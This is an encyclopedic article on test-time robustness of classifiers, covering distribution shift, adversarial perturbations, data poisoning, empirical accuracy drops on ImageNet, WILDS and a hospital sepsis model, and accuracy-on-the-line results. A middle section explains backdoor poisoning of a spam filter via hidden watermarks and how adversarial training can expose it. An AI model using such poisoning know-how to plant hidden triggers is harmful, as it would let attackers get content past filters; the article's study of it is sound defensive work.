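# Learning with test-time robustness: reliability on inputs that shift after training

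## What does it mean for a model to be robust at test time?

Test-time robustness is a trained model's ability to keep answering correctly on inputs that differ from its training data. The difference may be unintended, as when a hospital replaces its scanners or a new disease appears, or someone may create it to make the model fail. Researchers have studied the problem for more than two decades, mostly for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. Interest grew sharply with work from 2013 onward on adversarial examples, as Hanneke and Shaeiri recount in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026). Adversarial examples are typically images that a neural network mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice.

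### The ordinary guarantee and where it breaks

Suppose a hospital wants software that marks lung scans as normal or abnormal. In supervised classification, radiologists label past scans, and a learning algorithm (the learner) uses these training examples to produce a rule h that can label any scan. The error rate of h is the probability that it mislabels a random scan. The standard theory assumes that training scans and future scans are independent draws from one distribution, the training distribution P, so next year's patients differ from last year's only by chance.

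A model that fits its training examples can still fail on new inputs. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe a rule that memorises the label of every training example and answers 0 everywhere else. It makes no training errors but, in their example, gets half of all new inputs wrong. The remedy is to choose a set of candidate rules, called a concept class, before seeing the examples. One common class consists of halfspaces, which label points according to which side of a flat boundary they fall on. If each scan is plotted by its average brightness and the size of its largest shadow, a halfspace is everything on one side of a straight line.

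Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. The problem is realizable if some rule in the class is perfect on P. The agnostic setting doesn't assume that such a rule exists, so the learner can only try to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. This setting is usually more realistic, because two scans with the same brightness and shadow size may come from a sick patient and a healthy one.

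The amount of data ERM needs depends on how rich the class is. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a line, which label points 1 below some value and 0 above it, have VC dimension 1 because no cut-off labels the lower of two points 0 and the higher one 1. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and halfspaces in the plane have 3.

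For a finite class H in the realizable setting, the guarantee runs as follows. Given m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε training examples, ERM returns a rule with error at most ε, except with probability δ. With 1,000 candidate rules, an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, that comes to 231 examples. The proof is short:

1. Take a bad rule, one with error above ε. It labels a single random training example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε.
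2. The draws are independent, so it labels all m of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives the training set is at most |H|e^(−εm). The stated m brings this down to δ.

A similar bound holds for infinite classes, with the VC dimension d in place of ln|H|. In the agnostic setting, a learner needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant. In the realizable setting, it needs close to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, though the general bound for ERM multiplies d by an extra factor of log(1/ε). If d is infinite, no learner succeeds on every distribution.

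Now suppose the test inputs come from a different distribution Q, while the training examples still come from P. Step 1 fails because a bad rule is now one that errs on Q, and such a rule can err on a tenth of Q and never on P. It then labels each training example correctly with probability 1, but the proof needs that probability to be at most 0.9. Its chance of labelling all m examples correctly is 1^m = 1, so more data does not rule it out. Steps 2 and 3 still hold, but they establish only low error on P.

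Cut-offs on a line show how bad this can get. Suppose inputs below the correct cut-off of 0.7 have label 1, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the test inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Every training example then has label 1, so every cut-off from 0.5 upward fits perfectly. If ERM returns 0.5, it errs on 40% of the test inputs; if it returns 1, it errs on 60%. A million more examples from P would not rule out either cut-off, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

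### Who picks the test inputs

Theorists model the danger in three main ways, which differ in who controls the test inputs and in what each side knows.

| Threat | Who chooses the test inputs | What the chooser knows | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted distribution | Circumstance, or an adversary who commits to Q in advance | Possibly P and the correct rule, but not the training sample or the trained classifier | Nothing from Q, or a batch of unlabelled test inputs; test labels are rarely available |
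| Bounded change to each input | Chance draws an input from P, then an adversary alters it within limits | The input, its correct label and the classifier | The limits, before training; no test inputs |
| Free choice | An adversary, for the whole batch | P, the correct rule, the training examples, the algorithm and the classifier | The whole batch, without labels |

Under a shifted distribution, the test inputs are still independent draws from Q. An adversary may even have designed Q, but cannot react to the particular classifier. The lung-scan case comes from Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*: a system trained on scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, since no training scan contained any. They also explain why theoretical work is so often done without test labels. A platform that classifies messages may have public messages to train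 on and private ones to classify, and privacy rules may forbid anyone to read and label the private ones.

When changes are bounded, each input x is first drawn from P, and the adversary then replaces it with any member of its perturbation set U(x). For images, Hanneke and Shaeiri give the standard choice of U(x) as all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ρ. The classifier fails on x if it misclassifies any member of U(x), and its robust risk is the probability that it fails on a random x. This approach depends heavily on the learner knowing U in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues point to spammers who get explicit images past a detector by laying a large coloured rectangle over them, a plainly visible change that a small limit on each pixel does not cover.

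Under free choice, the learner first trains h. The adversary, who knows everything in the last row of the table, then picks any test inputs it likes. Finally, the learner looks at the unlabelled batch and decides which inputs to answer. If the learner had to answer every input, even a classifier that is right on 99.99% of P could score zero, because the adversary could fill the batch with copies of one scan that the classifier gets wrong. Guarantees here therefore concern selective classifiers, which may decline to label an input. PQ learning has the same goal, but its test inputs are random draws from Q.

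Even this adversary does not change the correct labelling rule. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that free choice of test inputs is interesting mainly in the realizable setting. There is no test distribution, so something else has to connect the test labels to the training labels, and there a fixed rule in the class does this.

These threats are hard to rank by severity, and a defence against free choice may not cover bounded changes, because the learner's powers also differ. A learner facing free choice sees the test batch and may decline to answer, while one facing bounded changes must label every input without having seen any of them.

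### What a shift can change

A shift from P to Q can change the inputs, the labels or the link between them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sorts these cases by factoring the joint probability of an input x and its label y in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y|x) = p(y)·p(x|y).

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. COVID-19 is an example if the task is to tell normal lung scans from abnormal ones. The disease produces new patterns in the lungs, but a radiologist would have called them abnormal in both 2018 and 2020.

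Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a familiar pneumonia might be several times as common as usual one winter, while sick lungs look the same as they always have. Label shift can reverse the best prediction for a scan because it can change p(y|x). Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of sick lungs and 10% of healthy ones. When 5% of patients are sick, a patient with the shadow has about a 30% chance of being sick, so "healthy" is the better guess. When 40% are sick, that chance rises to 84%, and "sick" is the better guess. If the scan determines the diagnosis with certainty, p(y|x) does not change, and the shift is also a covariate shift, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

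Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). The scan classifier could face it if its task were instead to recognise bacterial pneumonia. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy ground-glass opacity, a hazy pattern on chest X-rays. After 2020, doctors might label certain instances of it as COVID-19 pneumonia that they would earlier have labelled as bacterial pneumonia, so the correct label for the same image would change.

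One new disease can produce more than one kind of shift, depending on what the classifier has to predict. In the normal-or-abnormal task, its arrival makes abnormal scans more common, but this isn't a pure label shift because the abnormal scans now include patterns that none had before. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls such a change in p(x|y) conditional shift, and its examples include tumours that look different on different scanners. Terminology varies a good deal between papers. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) proposes population, prevalence and annotation shift as rough medical counterparts of covariate, label and concept shift. Goldwasser and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the correct rule, which most other authors call concept shift.

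The distinction matters because if only p(y|x) changes, the unlabelled test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so a learner cannot detect the change from them. This is why theories that give the learner only unlabelled test inputs generally assume covariate shift. Goldwasser and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They argue that it holds for detecting illegal images as long as the law depends only on the image, and that it fails if the law changes between training and use.

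### Corrupted training data

In data poisoning, the adversary tampers with the training examples before the learner sees them, and the test inputs are clean. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes this training-time adversary from a test-time adversary, which modifies the input after training.

The simplest case is estimating an average. If 99 readings are 10 and one bad reading is 10,000, the mean is 109.9 but the median is still 10. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* sets out the general model, in which a fraction 1 − ε of the data is uncorrupted and the remaining ε may be anything. For n readings from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the median is within about ε + 1/√n of the true mean.

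Corruption is harder to handle in high dimensions. Suppose each reading has d coordinates and the learner takes the median of each one. An attacker who places the bad points far out in every coordinate shifts each median by roughly ε, for a total error of about ε√d. With 1% corruption and 10,000 coordinates, that is a full standard deviation, up to a constant. The Tukey median is a point such that every flat cut through it leaves about half of the data on either side. Given enough data, its error is of order ε in any dimension, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible for large d. Filtering is an efficient alternative. Bad points that drag the mean a long way must also stretch the data in some direction, so the algorithm finds the direction of greatest spread, lowers the weight of the points most responsible for it, and repeats until no direction has unusually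 large spread.

None of this helps against a shift. If all the current readings are uncorrupted but next month's centre on 50, the median is still an excellent estimate of the current centre but not of next month's.

People sometimes confuse robustness at test time with robustness to corrupted training data. Vepakomma opens the test-time part of the notes with pictures of poisoned training images. Adversarial training is a test-time defence, although its name suggests an attack on training. The learner starts with clean examples, generates altered versions of them, and looks for a rule that labels both correctly. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat robust ERM as the formal counterpart of adversarial training. To achieve low robust risk after deployment, robust ERM selects the rule for which the fewest training examples have a misclassified member in their perturbation set.

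Backdoor attacks involve both training and test time. In an example from *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), an attacker adds an inconspicuous watermark, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, to spam emails, labels them "not spam" and slips them into a filter's training set. The filter learns to classify watermarked emails as "not spam". It handles ordinary mail normally, so a check on clean test data doesn't reveal the backdoor. Later the attacker puts the same watermark on new spam, and most of it gets through.

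The attack can succeed even when the planted emails are a tiny share of the total. Manoj and Blum prove this for cases that include linear classifiers whose honest data occupy only some of the available dimensions. The attacker hides the watermark in an unused direction, and the number of planted examples needed depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate but does not grow with the size of the clean training set. With the median, by contrast, a smaller bad fraction does less harm. Some problems are not vulnerable to this attack, because vulnerability depends on how far rules in the class can memorise arbitrary labels on inputs that never appear in honest data.

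Adversarial training can also expose a backdoor under certain assumptions, including that the training set contains enough watermarked examples. Roughly, if the perturbation sets include the watermark, a robust rule has to give a clean spam email and its watermarked copy the same label. But the planted watermarked copies are labeled as not spam, so no robust rule can fit both, and the robust training error stays suspiciously high.

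### Robustness to both at once

Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness*, ask whether one learner can withstand corruption of both its training data and its test inputs. They assume a clean distribution P*. The training examples come from a corrupted distribution within distance δ₁ of P*, and the test inputs may come from any distribution within δ₂ of P*. A rule's score is its worst loss over those test distributions, and η(δ) is the lowest score any rule in the class achieves when the test radius is δ.

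Awasthi and colleagues prove a general result for a learner that minimises its worst loss over all distributions within δ₁ + δ₂ of the corrupted one it trains on. Its loss on the true problem is at most η(2δ₁ + δ₂). By the triangle inequality, every permitted test distribution lies within δ₁ + δ₂ of the corrupted distribution, so it is in the set the learner trains against. Every distribution in that set lies within 2δ₁ + δ₂ of P*, so the learner's loss is no higher than the worst loss of the best rule for that wider radius. A class that contains a good test-robust rule therefore allows robustness to both training and test corruption, provided that both are measured with the same distance. Awasthi and colleagues do not expect the converse, and regard test-time robustness as the harder property to achieve.

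How useful this result is depends on how quickly η grows. When δ₁ and δ₂ both equal δ, the learner gets η(3δ) while the best rule gets η(δ). Suppose that each input can move by at most δ and that the best halfspace leaves a gap of 2δ between its boundary and the nearest point. Then η(δ) is zero but η(3δ) may well be nonzero, in which case no constant multiple of η(δ) bounds it. The result also assumes unlimited data and computing time.

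Awasthi and colleagues give efficient algorithms for specific problems. The main one learns halfspaces in the agnostic setting when the clean inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and corruption can move each input only a limited distance. It runs in polynomial time and achieves robust error within a constant factor of the best possible, plus a small ε, as long as δ₁ is at most a fixed fraction of δ₂. A halfspace compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with zero, and moving every coordinate by up to δ can change that sum by δ times the total absolute weight. A rule with low robust error must therefore have a small total absolute weight, so the algorithm searches only among such rules. A second version adds an outlier-removal step to tolerate a small fraction of arbitrarily bad training examples.

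They prove similar results for linear regression and for estimating a mean. The mean estimator minimises the average squared distance to the data plus 2(δ₁ + δ₂) times the average absolute distance, which places it between the mean and the median. On the hundred readings from before, it gives 109.9 when δ₁ + δ₂ is 0, 60.9 when it is 50, and 10 once it passes about 102. (The theorem itself covers only data in which no reading has moved further than δ₁.)

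The condition that δ₁ be small relative to δ₂ comes from the benchmark, the best possible loss on the test inputs. If those inputs are clean and some rule is perfect, that loss is zero, and a learner with corrupted examples cannot be sure of matching zero or any constant multiple of it. Awasthi and colleagues also compare the learner with an ideal learner that sees only the corrupted distribution too. This easier benchmark makes non-trivial guarantees possible in more cases, but because they are relative to the ideal learner, a learner can meet one and still have a high error at test time.

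## How much accuracy do standard classifiers lose after deployment?

The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the shift. Most careful measurements are of image classifiers, because researchers can collect new images for an old task and run published models on them.

### New images for an old task

ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For most of the 2010s, researchers ranked image classifiers by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to make a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs of similar age from the same website, Flickr, and paid workers to pick out the ones that showed each category, using the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points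 lower on the new images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance cannot explain this, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point. Overuse of the old test set does not seem to explain it either. Researchers had tuned their models against the same images for years, and if that had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less than the older ones, and each extra point on the old set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. (Tuning that inflated every score equally would escape this check.)

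That leaves some difference between the images. To find out how small a difference matters, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from one pool of photographs, according to how many workers had picked each image. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on the set that best matched the original selection rates, but rose by 2.1 points on the set of most frequently picked images. They had checked the labels in both sets by hand. The level of agreement required among workers therefore affected accuracy about as much as the choice of convolutional network, from the weakest after AlexNet to the strongest.

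Classifiers also lose accuracy on images degraded in ordinary use. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Every model is tested on the same corruptions, whereas an adversary would tailor the changes to one classifier. The score for each corruption is a network's total errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. On clean images, the later ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but on corrupted images it made 77% as many. It did better than AlexNet on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate overall. The extra errors caused by corruption had not shrunk, and by one measure they had grown slightly.

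The largest drop came from changing how objects are posed. ImageNet mostly shows a chair upright, from a usual angle and in a usual room. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers photograph household objects at home, with the background, rotation and viewpoint assigned at random. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on these images, even though the objects were mostly centred and unobstructed. Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories also occur in ImageNet, so the standard evaluation, as described in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), uses about 18,500 of the 50,000 images and accepts any ImageNet label that fits the object.

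The networks in these three studies date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores are now history. The test sets are still in use.

### Shifts between hospitals, places and times

A model may score lower on the shifted distribution Q only because Q is harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If the wheat grows more densely in North America, even a model trained on North American fields would do worse there. The fair comparison tests two models on the same North American images, one trained only on European fields and the other on a mixture of both.

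WILDS contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Koh and colleagues could make the fair comparison for four of them: cell images, wheat, land use and wealth. For most of the others, they had to use fresh data from P or an average over all groups as the reference. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | What differs at test time | Score | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
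| Animal species in camera-trap photos | Cameras | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | Experimental batch | Accuracy (%) | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Biochemical properties of molecules | Molecular structure | Average precision (%) | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in field photos | Country | Accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 49.6 |
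| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group, against the average | Accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Reviewers at the 10th percentile, against the average | Accuracy (%) | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Completion of computer code | Code repository | Accuracy (%) | 75.4 | 67.9 |

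The toxic-comment result shows that a model can fail even when the data don't change over time. Every demographic group appears in the training data, but the model does badly on comments that mention some of them, which is not visible in its average accuracy.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops, so these numbers do not measure the typical loss of accuracy under a shift. They also examined several real shifts that reduced accuracy only slightly, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and the sentiment of product reviews in new categories. Whether a shift reduces accuracy depends on what the model relies on, which is hard to tell from a description of the shift.

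### What happened in hospitals

Early treatment matters in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, so many US hospitals run software that warns staff about patients at risk. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released such a model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays.

The main measure in a study of Epic's sepsis prediction model was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the model reached 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a specificity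 of 83%, so it also raised alerts for 17% of patients without sepsis. The study's first author told MedCity News (2021) that it "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

Part of that gap comes from how sepsis was defined rather than from distribution shift. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. But results also varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations.

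Epic's original sepsis model used the same coefficients at every hospital. The second version, released in 2022, trains on each hospital's own records, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own tests had given the new version 0.83 to 0.86, so the company's claim was roughly accurate this time.

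Even so, the new version needed different cut-offs at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the higher cut-off could miss most of its cases. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients later developed sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients had become ill within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet.

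A model can also lose accuracy on later data from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays taken up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on other patients from the same dataset, but 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that ran until January 2022.

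### Shortcuts

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, show how a model can score well by relying on the wrong information. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
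|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on pooled data scored an AUC of 0.931 across the two hospitals combined, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital. The combined score was higher because the model could tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, achieves an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, partly from details such as the markers that label left and right.

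To check the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. In the main comparison, the AUC values for Indiana are imprecise because its data contain only 39 pneumonia cases. Differences in labelling also weaken the comparison, since curators labelled the Indiana images by hand while software labelled the rest from radiologists' reports.

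A feature like the hospital marker is a shortcut because it predicts the label on P for reasons that may not hold on Q. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning share one underlying problem, reliance on shortcuts. ERM does not discourage shortcuts, because a good one reduces errors on P.

### Underspecification

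With a shortcut like the hospital marker, the rule that does best on P does badly on Q. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different failure, in which many rules do equally well on P but only some do well on Q. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure could return any of these rules. The one it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that initialise a network.

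The simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. Then β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 1.1 with D = 1 both fit perfectly, but the first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 0.4%. More precise counts from the early weeks would not distinguish them.

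The second example uses real data. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many DNA variants, and some variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each group. All were about equally accurate on British patients similar to those in the training data, but their accuracy varied widely on patients from other backgrounds. A score's rank on the British test was only weakly correlated with its rank on the other test (0.135).

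"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" retrained large networks for images, language and health records, changing only incidental details such as the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 all scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet. In every application, the paper found copies that performed about equally well on data like their training data but differently on other inputs, though the evidence was sometimes subtle.

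Results are more extreme on the tissue slides from WILDS. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many networks on these slides. Networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, the level of random guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each type of network over ten training runs, so the random seed does not fully explain it. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the spread considerably.

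Giving up a true shortcut lowers accuracy on P, so a developer who looks only at P will resist it. An underspecified procedure may already be able to produce a reliable rule without losing accuracy on P, but nobody can identify that rule without some test or knowledge from outside P.

### Accuracy on the line

For many shifts, a model's accuracy on P reveals a great deal about its accuracy on Q, even though underspecification suggests it would reveal little. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on P. For several shifts, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. The R² values, where 1 is a perfect fit, were 0.996 for the new ImageNet test set, 0.997 for one re-collection of CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten categories) and 0.984 for the satellite images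 in WILDS. Training for longer, using more data from P or changing a network's size only moved a model along the line.

The line lies off the diagonal, where accuracy on P and Q would be equal. Standard bounds guarantee only that the two accuracies must be close if P and Q are close. Here the accuracies are far apart, but one still predicts the other.

The line fits best after each accuracy a is replaced by Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. A toy model from Miller and colleagues could explain the line. Labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x with label y has d coordinates, drawn from a Gaussian with centre yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ has length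 1.

1. On P, y(θ·x) is Gaussian with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier is right when this quantity is positive, so Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) = θ·μ/σ.
2. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes σ to γσ. The same calculation gives Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ.
3. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen beforehand. The last term is therefore of order 1/√d and vanishes as d grows.

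The remaining relationship is a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 84% accuracy on P gets 76% on Q, and one with 98% on P gets 92% on Q.

Recht and colleagues derive a line differently, by giving each model a skill s and each image a difficulty drawn from a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. On the stretched scale, a model's accuracy is (s − m)/√(v + 1). Each test set has its own m and v, but a model's accuracy on each is linear in s, so the two accuracies are linear in each other. In both toy models, a line can arise without anything unusual about the classifiers, though neither model is evidence that real images work this way.

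Once the line has been fitted to a few models, it can be used to predict another model's accuracy on Q from its accuracy on P. Fitting it normally requires labels from Q. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other does too, with a similar slope. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so it offers a way to estimate the accuracy line without labels from Q.

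### Where the line weakens or reverses

The third step of the toy model holds only if the shift direction is unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to point directly against it, so that the last term is no longer small. The toy model therefore suggests that classifiers with equal accuracy on P can differ greatly in accuracy under attack.

The argument also assumes that the random variation in the inputs keeps its shape. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while ordinary Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions. On CIFAR-10 images with such noise, Miller and colleagues found that a line fit the results with an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the R² rose to 0.93. This supports the explanation for one kind of noise but doesn't explain the tissue slides, where they found no clear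 line. On camera-trap photos, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a line fairly well (R² of 0.88), but models trained from scratch did so only loosely (0.54).

A higher score on P can even go with a lower score on Q, for example when models rely on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Suppose the ink gives the right answer for 95% of training images and the lesion's appearance gives it for 85%. In a clinic where nobody draws marks, relying on ink is no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. A model that uses ink for a randomly chosen fraction w of images, and appearance for the rest, then has accuracy 85 + 10w on P and 85 − 35w on Q. Among such models, each additional point of accuracy on P lowers accuracy on Q by 3.5 points.

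Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data can have the same effect when the inputs contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Roughly, a model that fits mislabelled examples has to tell them apart from similar, correctly labelled ones, and can use nuisance features to do so. This may do little harm on P, but it can make the model less accurate if those features shift. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error on Q under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. Real datasets often contain wrong labels, so developers should check that a line exists before they rely on it.

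### Effective robustness and CLIP

If accuracy on Q rises linearly with accuracy on P, a model can improve on Q just by improving on P. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on Q minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its accuracy on P. For the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues fitted the line as 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model with 80% on the old set should therefore get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 73%, its effective robustness is 4.4 points.

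*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean accuracy on Q divided by accuracy on P. That ratio is easier to compute, but it rises with accuracy on P even among models that are exactly on the line. Two models on the ImageNet line with 60% and 80% accuracy on the old set have ratios of 0.77 and 0.86, although neither is more robust than the line predicts.

Few models had much effective robustness on natural shifts of ImageNet until OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions, collected from the web, by matching each image to its caption. It classifies a photograph by picking the category whose short description best matches the image, and needs no training on ImageNet's labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with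 a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. On sketches of the ImageNet categories, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ResNet 25.2%.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including the amount and variety of its training data, its use of captions and its training method. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They recovered the original Flickr text for part of ImageNet and trained CLIP-style models on those images and their text. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was more robust mainly because its training images were more diverse, and that the other differences contributed little or nothing.

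An experiment by Miller and colleagues also suggests that captions are not essential. They used networks trained on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10's training images, to classify both the original CIFAR-10 test images and a re-collected set. The results lay above the usual line and closer to the diagonal, while CLIP models were only slightly above the line. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from patterns that a model learns from P and that help only on P. The networks trained on ImageNet still lost some accuracy on the re-collected images, so those images must also be harder for current methods.

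CLIP's results should be read differently because it was trained on a large collection from the web, not on ImageNet. That collection contains many sketches and odd camera angles, so a shift for a model trained on ImageNet may hardly be one for CLIP. In the toy model, the extra data can carry information about Δ, so θ and Δ are no longer independent.

However, training on broad data does not always increase effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or satellite images improved on both P and Q but stayed on the old line. They also cite a concurrent study, which found that pretrained models gain accuracy but lose effective robustness as they continue training on the task's own data.

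Architecture can matter too. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares ConvNeXt, a standard image network, with a version whose internal features rotate with the image when it is turned by 90 degrees. Both learned to recognise pets from one dataset and were tested on dogs from another, collected in a different part of the world with different cameras. The rotation-aware version was 15.3 points more accurate on the new dogs. Its lead was only 2.3 points on tissue slides from new hospitals, although one might expect it to help most there because the slides' orientation carries no meaning. Both leads are measured only on Q, so they include any advantage the rotation-aware version already had on P.

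## When does low training error carry over to a different distribution?

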